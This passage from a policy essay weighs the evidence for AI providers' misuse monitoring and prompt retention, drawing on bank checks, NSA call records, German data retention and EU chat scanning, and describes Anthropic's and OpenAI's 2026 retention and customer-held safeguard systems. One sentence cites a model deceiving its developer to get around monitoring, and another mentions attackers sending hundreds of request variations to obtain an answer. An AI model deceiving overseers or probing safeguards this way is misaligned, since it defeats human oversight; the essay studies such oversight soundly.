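Companies also publish individual cases in their threat reports. One well-documented case is better evidence that a measure can work than a count of a million bans, but it rarely shows that the company needed the intrusive part, and the attack through Claude Code did not. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but gives no figures. Both this announcement and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) repeat the argument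 for connecting separate requests. Agreement between two competitors makes the argument plausible, but a regulator still needs to know how many cases companies caught with stored data that they would have missed by checking each request on its own.

Testers can answer that question by planting cases. With the company's permission, they pose as attackers among ordinary users, and the reviewers don't know which accounts are theirs. Suppose they run 100 simulated attacks. Software that examines each request separately catches 35, and software that can look back over 30 days catches 40. Only the five additional cases are evidence for retaining data, and a difference that small could be chance. The test should also include harmless accounts that look suspicious, because software that flagged every account would catch all 100 attacks.

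In a staged rollout, a company first applies the measure to randomly chosen accounts and compares them with the rest. This works for common problems such as fraud. If confirmed fraud falls by a fifth among monitored accounts and stays level among the others, the measure probably caused the fall. But some fraudsters may have moved to unmonitored accounts, which would make the measure look better than it is. Before-and-after comparisons are easier but weaker, since a new model or a wave of automated accounts can change the figures at the same time. They are often the only evidence of results for measures applied to everyone at once, including most of the bank checks, telephone records laws and message scanning that governments have tried.

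Any of these figures can be checked against reports from outsiders. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of operational incidents. A company could make the same comparison for misuse. If customers, journalists and the police bring it 50 confirmed cases, and its monitoring had already flagged 20 of them, its real detection rate is about 40%.

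An auditor needs access to the flags, the reviewers' decisions and a sample of the conversations that nobody flagged. Intrusive measures can hinder outside testing. When Anthropic began to keep Fable 5 prompts for 30 days, some independent evaluators withheld their test questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. An auditor also needs figures that each company defines in the same way. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* follows templates that EU law prescribes, but it covers ChatGPT Search and not conversations in general. A similar template for conversation monitoring could cover flags, errors and results at each stage of review.

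### Matching the evidence to the intrusion

The more a measure intrudes on privacy, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Canadian law already follows this principle to some extent, since courts might not require social science evidence when a measure limits a right only minimally. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan describe a restrictive approach for policymakers under which a measure that infringes rights is acceptable only if it is highly effective, serves a highly important goal and is very likely to work.

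| Intrusion | Evidence before the measure starts | Evidence to continue it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight: software checks each request and stores nothing | A reasoned explanation and a measured false-positive rate | Yearly figures on flags and mistakes |
| Moderate: the company keeps suspicious conversations for 90 days and staff read some of them | A test with planted cases, including harmless ones | Precision at each stage of review, with an outside check of a sample |
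| Deep: the company keeps everyone's conversations under their names | A planted-case test of what retention adds to a milder system, and an estimate of marginal benefit | An independent audit, and a staged rollout or before-and-after comparison if the harm is common enough |

A measure should move down a row if a flag has serious consequences. Software that automatically alerts the police, even if it stores nothing, needs far better evidence than software that shows the user a warning.

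This rule could delay protection against the worst dangers, for which evidence is hardest to get, so it needs an exception for urgent threats. If the company can point to a concrete danger, it could start a deep measure for up to six months with only a reasoned explanation. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan recommend temporary measures of this kind to gain time and collect information, but warn that they can have unintended effects on rights. The measure should end automatically unless the company produces the missing evidence, because otherwise the company would have little reason to look for it.

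The company should also write down in advance which result would count as failure. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a study of errors in data sets, did this for a claim about how fast prices react. It set a rule beforehand to claim a fast effect only if the measure reached 0.30. The measure came to 0.068, so the paper made no such claim, but it admits that the temptation to relax the threshold "was real". The temptation will be stronger for a company that has spent a year building a monitoring system.

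### Events too rare to count

None of this directly shows whether a measure prevents an engineered epidemic. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 5% a year and a measure halves it. The chance of five years with no attack would be about 77% without the measure and about 88% with it, so five such years are almost no evidence that the measure works. A single attack wouldn't prove that the measure had failed either, since it might have prevented another.

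For such events, an assessor has to examine the steps that lead to the harm. Planted cases show how much the monitoring detects, and ordinary conversations show how often it flags harmless users. A drill can measure the time from flag to decision and from decision to action. Outside testers can compare the model with open-weight models to see what an attacker would lose by switching to one.

Near misses can also provide evidence. For example, the company might discover a user's harmful plan only after the model has helped with part of it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes near misses, while California's SB 53 covers some events that only increase risk, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If near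 misses become less frequent while the company looks equally hard for them, the measure may be working. If the company finds none, it should plant test cases to check whether it could have found any before concluding that the measure works.

The results will still be uncertain, so the estimate of marginal benefit should be a range. Suppose experts put the share of harm passing through the provider at 20 to 40%, the detection rate at 20 to 60%, the share stopped in time at 25 to 75% and the share not displaced at 10 to 70%. The measure would then prevent between 1 and 126 of every 1,000 units of harm. A company that announced only the midpoint would be hiding how little it knew. The highest estimate for the share not displaced is seven times the lowest, while for each of the other inputs it is at most three times the lowest. The company would therefore learn more by studying where blocked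 users go than by testing its classifier again.

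## What bank checks, telephone records and message scanning achieved

Governments have used similar measures for decades. Banks check their customers and report suspicious payments, telephone companies have kept records of calls, and messaging services search for images of child sexual abuse. Like prompt retention, all three affect mostly innocent people to find a few guilty ones. Evaluators have found less benefit than defenders of these measures promised, partly because hardly anyone collected the data needed to measure it.

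### Banks: millions of reports, little money recovered

Banks report suspicious payments to a government office, which passes some of the reports to the police. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, issued its first forty recommendations in April 1990, according to RUSI's *Deep Impact*. The system has therefore had more than 35 years to produce results. American firms alone filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year.

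Criminals nevertheless keep nearly all their money. UN figures for 2009, reported by the trade site Ledger Insights, suggest that authorities failed to intercept about 99.8% of criminal proceeds. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that EU countries finally confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. The intercepted and confiscated money includes some that police found without help from banks, so the banks' own contribution is smaller.

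Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, asks in the subtitle of *Anti-money laundering* (2020) whether anti-money-laundering policy is the world's least effective policy experiment. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimates that the authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance. Pol says these figures are rough, but even if compliance cost a tenth of his estimate, businesses would still spend ten dollars for every dollar intercepted.

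Pol also found that the system never had a measurable target for reducing serious crime, which was its main purpose. Evaluators have rated countries on "effectiveness" since 2014, but Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, objects that many of the "outcomes" they rate are activities. A country could score well by handling reports promptly even if crime stayed the same.

Defenders reply that recovered money is the wrong measure. Life is harder for a drug dealer who has to hide cash in a wall because no bank will take it, even though the authorities have recovered nothing. A bank report can also help to convict someone who has already spent the money. A 2020 survey by the US Government Accountability Office gives this second point some support. About 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used such reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, though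 the survey doesn't show how many of those investigations would have failed without them.

The claim about deterrence has less support. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence on the whole system and found no evidence that the laws had deterred money laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries pushed poorer ones to adopt the rules but left critical parts unimplemented at home. Some deterrence may exist, since it is hard to detect, but after three decades anyone who relies on it should be able to show some evidence of it.

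An AI company with a duty to report suspicious users would have incentives similar to a bank's. By Pol's estimate, businesses pay about $8 billion a year in penalties under anti-money-laundering laws, while a bank that reports an innocent customer usually pays nothing. Banks are therefore safer reporting too much, and the police receive more reports than they can read. Europol found in 2017 that national authorities investigated only about one report in ten further.

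The comparison with banks is less useful for AI attacks too rare to count, because money laundering happens every day and researchers can at least try to estimate what share of it the authorities stop. An AI company can refuse a dangerous request at once, whereas a bank often learns that a payment was criminal long after the money has gone.

### American telephone records: one taxi driver in seven years

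Until 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said, and the NSA kept them for five years. Analysts started from a number they suspected of links to terrorism, then looked up its contacts and its contacts' contacts. In 2012 they used fewer than 300 starting numbers. The argument for keeping everyone's records was that a pattern may become visible only later, and AI companies now make the same argument for keeping prompts.

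The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent executive-branch agency, examined the programme after Edward Snowden disclosed it. Its members received classified briefings and reviewed the cases that officials considered successes. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack. In January 2014 the Board recommended ending the programme, and its chairman explained the findings to Congress in February (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*).

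Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the majority's test was too narrow, since call records can also help investigators rule out a link or decide which lead to follow first. This objection is reasonable, because after a bombing in one city it helps to learn quickly that the bomber has no contacts in another. But the NSA could have recorded how often this happened and what investigators did differently as a result, and without such a record nobody can weigh the benefit.

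In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one. The companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a number that a court had approved. In 2017 the NSA still collected about 534 million records, including duplicates, from only 40 targets. In 2020 PCLOB reported that the programme had cost over $100 million in three years and had produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led the FBI to look into a person and then drop the matter, and the other led it to open an investigation.

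The NSA also kept receiving records that were wrong or that it had no right to hold. Its staff worked hard to fix the errors, but they recurred, and by 2019 the agency had shut the programme down. A letter from the time cited the "unique complexities" of using records that companies had created for business purposes. The Board considered whether this error rate was unusual but could not establish whether a comparison with other programmes was feasible (PCLOB).

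The Board's way of judging success is probably the most useful part of this history for an AI company. The company can ask the recipient of each alert whether it contained anything new and what happened next, since the number of alerts is weak evidence of success. The problems with the data are relevant too, because a safety team that searches logs designed for billing or debugging may also find them unreliable for its purpose.

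The poor results of the NSA's telephone records programme are less applicable to prompt retention. A call record shows only that two telephones were connected, whereas a stored chatbot conversation may contain part of the attack. Prompt retention could therefore work better than the NSA's programme did, but it also intrudes more.

### German clearance rates, with and without stored records

From 2008, a German law required telephone companies to store call and location records for six months. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled it in March 2010. The Ministry of Justice then asked the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law whether the end of retention had left gaps in protection. Albrecht's *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* describes the institute's study, which compared laws and used crime statistics.

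The researchers looked at *clearance rates*, the share of recorded crimes for which the police identify a suspect, from 1987 to 2010. They found no sign that the end of retention had changed these rates, according to a translation by the German Working Group on Data Retention, which campaigns against such laws. They also saw no effect of retention in the rates for computer and internet crime, or in the rates for 2008, when the stored records were generally available. Switzerland had stored such records for about ten years, but a comparison of German and Swiss rates for 2009 gave no indication that this had helped Swiss police solve more crimes.

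*Der Spiegel* suggested in 2012 that the ministry, whose minister opposed retention, had received the report it wanted. The Max Planck Institute's *Empirische Studie des Max-Planck-Instituts für ausländisches und internationales Strafrecht* (2012) replied that the magazine's account shortened and misinterpreted the events.

A more serious weakness is that the method could hardly have detected a modest benefit. The researchers noted that recorded crimes vastly outnumber police requests for call data. Germany recorded about six million crimes a year at the time, so if stored records had solved an extra 5,000, including some murders, the national clearance rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The study is good evidence against the claim that the police cannot do their work without retention, but it doesn't show that retention never solves a case.

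Clearance rates would also miss crimes prevented by fear of detection. Wolfgang Maennig and a co-author looked for that effect in eleven EU countries that had introduced data retention at least temporarily (*The Impact of Data Retention on Crime*, University of Hamburg, 2026). After controlling for unemployment, age structure and other influences, they found that property crime was 7 to 8% lower two years after a country introduced retention. They attribute most of the fall to deterrence because clearance rates rose only slightly. They found no significant effect on violent crime, and Maennig warns that the deterrent may wear off as offenders adapt.

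This is the best recent evidence that mass storage of records can reduce crime, and it complicates the earlier German result. But eleven countries is a small sample, and the same directive required EU members to introduce retention at around the same time, so other changes in those years may explain part of the fall. The finding is also hard to use as a legal justification for retention, because the EU's Court of Justice does not allow general retention of traffic and location data to prevent theft, and violent crime, which is more serious, did not fall. Germany's government is nevertheless drafting a new law with a three-month retention period.

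An AI company can't assume that its monitoring will deter people as much, because an attacker can switch to an open-weight model more easily than a car thief can avoid the telephone network. The Max Planck study's difficulty with measurement is the more useful lesson. A company that compared only total cybercrime before and after it began keeping prompts would have the same difficulty, because its own cases would be too few to notice among millions of others.

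### Scanning messages for abuse images

EU privacy law has protected the confidentiality of online messages since December 2020, but a temporary 2021 regulation let providers keep searching them voluntarily for child sexual abuse. Providers use fingerprint matching and image classifiers, as AI companies do, and some also run software that looks for *grooming*, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse the child.

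The regulation required providers to report their error rates, and required member states to report how many children they had identified and how many offenders they had convicted. The Commission then had to assess whether the scheme was proportionate. As written, this is the best evaluation plan of any measure in this section.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives these error rates for 2024:

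| Provider | Error rate | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 of 1,834 flagged items turned out on human review not to be abuse material |
| Meta | 0.12% | Users got about 1,800 of 1.5 million items restored on appeal |
| Yubo, a social app | 13% | Share of grooming flags on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | No accounts restored out of no appeals |
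| Microsoft | None | The company said it had too little data |

These rates are not comparable. If Meta removes a photograph that a father sent to his child's doctor, and he is too frightened to appeal, Meta's method counts the removal as correct. LinkedIn's perfect score comes from dividing zero by zero. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) had already pointed out that reversals on appeal are not necessarily false positives in the statistical sense. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, more than three years after the regulation, but the providers didn't use it for that year's figures, saying it had come too late.

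The 2025 report gives an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used fingerprint tool, wrongly matches at most one image in 50 billion. This measures how often the tool mistakes one image for another and doesn't show whether the images on the list are illegal. The 2023 report says reviewers may reject some matches because there is no common list and because EU and American law differ.

The 2025 report also mistakenly treats a classifier's precision of 99% as equivalent to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 9.6 million false alarms, so its precision would be below 0.3%.

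National figures are worse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for the companies' reports, counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, but Poland told the Commission of 117. Member states reported 22,473 identified children for 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figure includes cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that all the convictions they counted came from cases that began with the companies' reports. Estonia had 4 such convictions in 2024 and Sweden had 14, and more may follow as courts finish their cases.

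As messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning, reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. This created a natural test of scanning that almost no one used. If most of those reports had led to rescues, the number of identified children should have dropped sharply, but it fell by about 4%. Because the national statistics are so poor, this could mean that most reports were of little use, or only that the statistics could not have shown the change.

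The Commission concludes that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality. It refuses to judge proportionality by the number of children rescued, because abuse does such grave harm to each child. It then says that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate", which is nearly what it said in 2023. That statement is hard to defend when the data are insufficient, because without usable data there would be no such indications even if the derogation were disproportionate. The proportionality test requires whoever defends an interference to justify it.

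Birgit Sippel, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on extending the rules, drew a stricter conclusion from the 2023 report. She proposed dropping grooming detection because the Commission had no data on whether it worked (Agence Europe's *Voluntary search for online child sexual abuse material*). The proposal failed, and the current rules still allow grooming detection.

Some cases support message scanning. In a speech published by the European Commission, the commissioner responsible, Ylva Johansson, described a Dutch operation, based partly on companies' reports, that stopped 150 offenders. In France, one report from Snapchat led to an investigation of 700 suspects in 73 countries and at least 31 arrests. Scanning has certainly made some children safer, and removing an image spares the victim from having more strangers see it. But these cases do not show how much of this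 benefit required scanning everyone's messages, or which tools found the offenders.

Fingerprinting tools such as PhotoDNA work because the police already know the image. AI companies have no list of known conversations in which people plan an attack, so monitoring conversations is much more like detecting grooming. Yubo's 13% error rate comes from a service where moderators confirmed 3,742 cases of grooming that year. The rate would be higher on a general chatbot, where the danger is rarer.

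### The EU rules in December 2026

The temporary regulation lapsed on April 3, 2026 because Parliament and the member states could not agree to extend it. Europol's director had warned that investigations would suffer and said the agency had processed 1.1 million tips from the American clearing house in 2025 (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning anyway (Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*), so researchers can't treat the following months as a period without scanning.

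In July the EU adopted a replacement that applies until April 3, 2028 (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and audio. A person must confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the provider reports it, and the provider may store the data for at most 12 months. The Commission's next evaluation is due in early 2028, 18 months after the regulation took effect and only weeks before it expires, so legislators will have to negotiate any further extension largely without it.

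The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have extended scanning to encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally excluded those messages. A sixth round of talks in September failed to settle the scanning of private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). As of late November, negotiators still disagreed about whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, and whether it should be limited to specific targets with a judge's approval (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on December 2, and the next round of talks is scheduled for December 8. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning before the ambassadors met, according to Breyer, who campaigns against the law (*EU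 Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026).

### The figures nobody collected

In all these cases officials counted what was easy to count.

| Measure | What they counted | What they could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Bank checks | Reports, money seized, penalties | How much crime the checks prevented, and how many cases depended on a report |
| NSA call records | Starting numbers, records, intelligence reports | How often the records helped to rule out a threat, and whether the error rate was unusual |
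| German call records | Crimes recorded and cleared | How many cases the police solved only because of stored records |
| Message scanning | Items flagged, reports, appeals | How often each tool was wrong, and which reports led to a rescue or a conviction |

Nobody kept a proper count of harm to innocent people either, such as closed bank accounts or police visits to the wrong house. Poor records seem to be common in surveillance. The Max Planck researchers reviewed more than 3,200 German legal provisions that authorise surveillance and found that the authorities needed to document their use of these powers much better (Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025)).

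Such figures are very hard to reconstruct afterwards. A detective who closed a case three years ago won't remember whether a tip from a technology company mattered. Designers should therefore build record-keeping into the system before it processes its first conversation.

Most important, each flag needs a number that stays with it until the matter ends. Suppose an AI company's software flags a conversation about hospital networks, a reviewer confirms the danger, and the company tells the police. The company records which tool raised the flag and whether it needed stored prompts to do so. The police record whether they already knew of the user, the question that exposed the NSA's second programme. They later record whether they made an arrest, found nothing or never opened the file. The EU's new regulation is far less demanding and states only that a provider may ask the police to acknowledge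 receipt of a report.

The company can track outcomes without keeping conversations if it deletes the text on schedule and keeps only the flag's number, the tool, the dates and the result. It can't force the police to reply, but it can agree with them on a short reply form before it sends the first report. A legislature that requires reporting can also require replies.

The company also has to define what counts as an error before launch, without relying on user complaints. Reviewers could check a separate random sample of flags for each tool. The company also has to plan any before-and-after comparison or staged rollout before launch, because it can't recover a baseline or a comparison group once the measure covers everyone.

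The evaluation should be ready well before the decision on renewal. If a measure runs for two years, the company could stop collecting data for the evaluation after 15 months, give an outside evaluator three months to examine the data, and leave six months to debate renewal.

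## Looking for a less intrusive alternative: the 2026 dispute over prompt retention

When Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records in 2015, it left the records with the telephone companies and let the agency request only those linked to a suspect. In 2026, AI companies and their business customers argued about a similar change. In June, Anthropic began keeping every prompt that organisations sent to its most capable models. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems that leave the prompts under the customer's control and use software to search them for misuse.

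At the necessity step, judges usually have to imagine the less intrusive measure, but here two companies described one within three months.

### How to compare alternatives

An assessor can work through the necessity step in four stages:

1. List the alternatives, including combinations of mild measures and systems that the company could build within a reasonable time.
2. Estimate how well each one serves the stated aim, using the same kind of evidence for all of them.
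3. Compare how deeply each one intrudes, by asking the same questions about it as about the original measure.
4. Ask who bears the cost of each one, in money, work and risk.

The list of alternatives is the easiest part of the test to manipulate. A company that compares keeping every prompt only with doing nothing will conclude that it has to keep them all. The comparison should start from what the company already does. If its model refuses most dangerous requests, the company should compare ways of catching the rest.

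Costs matter because an alternative may be milder for users only by shifting expenses to someone else. A hospital that keeps its own logs needs storage and staff who can tell, at any hour, whether an alert is an attack or routine maintenance. A village surgery, unlike a large bank, doesn't have such staff. A higher price doesn't automatically rule out an alternative, but a system that most customers can't run isn't an alternative for them. Risk also matters, because if the milder measure misses more attacks, the harm falls on victims who have no contract with anyone in the dispute.

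### Equally well, or nearly as well

In his book *Proportionality* (2012), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, argues that a measure fails the necessity test only if a less intrusive alternative would advance its aim to the same extent. If the alternative works slightly less well, the measure passes, and the judge considers the difference at the balancing step.

Barak's court had reasoned this way in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the route of Israel's separation barrier. Retired officers proposed a route that would have spared more of the villagers' farmland. The court accepted the army's view that this route was less secure, so the army's route passed the necessity step. The judges then struck down much of it at the balancing step, because the small gain in security did not justify the extra harm to the farmers.

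David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, objects in *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014) that almost every measure would pass the necessity step under the strict view, since two measures hardly ever work equally well. Always requiring the mildest measure would be no better, because governments could then achieve very little. He proposes considering every alternative that achieves the aim in "a real and substantial manner", the phrase Canadian courts use, and then asking whether one of them is preferable given both its effectiveness and its effect on rights. The drawback is that judges would start weighing gains against harms before the balancing step, where Barak wants them to do it openly.

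In the earlier example of 100 simulated attacks, software that could search the provider's 30-day archive caught 40. Suppose it would catch 38 if the customer held the logs instead. The archive would pass the necessity step on Barak's view, because searching it catches two more attacks. It would probably fail on Bilchitz's view, since searching the customer's logs catches 95% as many attacks with much less intrusion. A judge following Barak might still reject the archive at the next step, balancing. The disagreement therefore matters most in a review that stops before the balancing step, such as an internal assessment that ends once the safety team has marked the archive as necessary.

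The strict view also requires more precision than anyone is likely to have. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 38% from one of 40%, testers would need about 9,000 simulated attacks on each system, if they used different attacks for each. In practice, the result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics have to show that the alternative works equally well, they will nearly always lose. But the burden is on whoever defends the intrusion, so the company should have to show that the alternative works worse.

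### From refusing a request to keeping everything

The table lists six ways to deal with misuse of a model, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Measure | What remains afterwards | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Nothing extra | Openly dangerous requests | Requests that look harmless |
| A classifier checks each request in real time | Nothing, or a score | Dangerous requests that the model would have answered | Work spread over separate conversations or accounts |
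| Software analyses conversations in aggregate | Descriptions of large groups of conversations | New kinds of misuse | The person responsible |
| The provider keeps only flagged conversations | The flagged text | Repeated misuse, once something sets off an alarm | Everything before the first alarm |
| The customer keeps the logs | All text, with the customer | Patterns over time within one organisation | Misuse by the customer itself |
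| The provider keeps everything | All text, with the provider | Patterns over time and across customers | Patterns that take longer than the retention period |

A real-time classifier can detect a pattern that develops over the course of an hour in one conversation, because most chat software sends the whole conversation so far with each new request. But it keeps no record of what the same person asked in earlier conversations.

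Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that analyses conversations in aggregate, in December 2024. A Claude model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries and gives analysts a description of each group. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that groups must reach a minimum size, that an automated check removes identifying details, and that the analysis never examines a particular customer's behaviour. Because of that last rule, Clio cannot catch a particular attacker when used this way. It can reveal a new kind of misuse, which engineers can then train a real-time classifier to recognise.

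Even under a ZDR agreement, Anthropic could already keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. For customers with these agreements, the June rule therefore extended retention to conversations the software had not flagged.

One of Anthropic's mistakes shows why a company might want to keep unflagged conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological misuse were switched off for contractors who rated the model's answers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording flags. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could later run another classifier over them, which flagged 62 that did not come from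 authorised testers. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. If it had kept only flagged conversations, it would have had nothing to examine. The gap affected contractors, not customers, but any classifier can fail in this way.

Providers also have an option between keeping flagged text and keeping all of it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. A provider could delete the text and keep only a count of blocked requests for each account, or a short label for each conversation. That would be less revealing, though a list of labels such as "medical, legal, medical, job search" can still reveal a good deal about someone.

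The order in the table depends on whose privacy is at stake. For a bank that wants to protect its clients' files, keeping the logs itself is much better than giving them to Anthropic. But a bank employee who asked a chatbot about depression might prefer that a stranger in San Francisco read the conversation rather than someone in the bank's security department. The engineer in *Bărbulescu* lost his job because his employer read his messages.

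### Anthropic's rule and its reasons

An internal report on data retention reached Anthropic's leaders on March 29, 2026, according to the company's public Frontier Safety Roadmap. On May 5 Anthropic decided not to set a further public goal on the subject, and mentioned a major project on retention for "certain future models". The rule took effect on June 9 with the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

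Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of misuse that is visible only across many requests. In the first, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping the model will eventually answer one. The second is a long campaign, such as state espionage or data theft for extortion. The second example supports the retention rule better. Counting blocked requests might reveal the hundreds of variations without keeping anyone's text for a month. But a careful espionage campaign may never trigger a block, so detecting it probably requires a record of what the attacker asked.

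The August risk report adds that a thief who steals a customer organisation's access key can use the model to attack that organisation. According to rud.is, Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests. This is the best public evidence for the rule, though it does not show that Anthropic had to hold the data itself or keep it for 30 days.

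Anthropic also expected the data to help it reduce false alarms. That would benefit users, since a classifier that wrongly blocks a nurse's question inconveniences the nurse even if it stores no data.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the archived conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after the software has flagged it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stay in the cloud provider's environment. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use them for anything unrelated to safety.

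Anthropic also promised to delete them after 30 days "in almost all cases". A commenter on Hacker News worried that "almost" could allow broad exceptions. The exceptions are flagged conversations and data that the law requires Anthropic to keep, which are narrower than the commenter feared but not trivial.

An organisation could limit retention to a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others, but it could not use the new models without retention. Forrester warned that using one of these models overrode a negotiated zero-retention agreement for traffic to that model. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result.

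### Two systems that leave the prompts with the customer

On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. Prompts and answers either stay on the customer's infrastructure or are stored by OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. A customer who thinks the software is wrong can appeal, and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. A pharmaceutical company whose toxicology work triggers an alert might therefore have to reveal some of it to get its access back.

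Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. As Anthropic describes the system, a customer can store its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

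Storage with the customer, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two customers of the same system can have quite different protection. A buyer who hears that a supplier "uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" should ask which of these options the supplier has switched on.

| Question | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on |
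|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the logs? | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud provider | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys? | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What does the provider's staff see after a flag? | The conversation, if an approved reviewer opens it | The alert's category and severity | Not specified in the announcement; no staff review is required |
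| Who investigates? | Anthropic | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

More than a hundred customers helped design Anthropic's system. Eight members of a group representing the largest American banks worked on what data automated review may access and when, if ever, a person may look at it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that their work took months. They had good reason to insist on reviewing flags themselves, because strict rules govern who may read privileged legal documents or non-public financial information.

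Neither system is "zero retention" in the ordinary sense, because someone has to store the prompts for the software to search. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* notes that Anthropic still requires customers to keep data that its systems can monitor. Reports differ on how long they must keep it. The Stack writes that customers can apply their own retention policies, while the DeepLearning.AI comparison says that the 30-day period still applies.

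### How software can read what staff cannot

As the DeepLearning.AI comparison notes, a provider's systems may be able to see prompts that its employees can't. The provider's software has to decrypt and read the prompts wherever they are, so privacy depends on what that software can send back to the provider.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses technology that could limit this. In *confidential computing*, a processor keeps a program's data encrypted in memory so whoever runs the machine cannot read it. With *remote attestation*, the processor also produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running. In a typical design, the customer's system releases the key that decrypts the prompts only after checking that the statement matches a version of the program it has approved. The program then reads the prompts inside the protected area and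 sends out a label such as "cyber, severe".

Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An update can let the provider learn much more even if the prompts stay in the same place under the same keys. For example, the approved program might send out only ten fixed labels, while a new version can also send a one-sentence summary. Customers therefore need to check each version themselves, which very few could do, or have someone they trust check it.

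Gogia, the analyst, thinks that this kind of checking is harder than building the system. The DeepLearning.AI comparison noted around the time of the announcements that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations did not affect ZDR customers, but a judge might rule differently if OpenAI stored their prompts, even encrypted.

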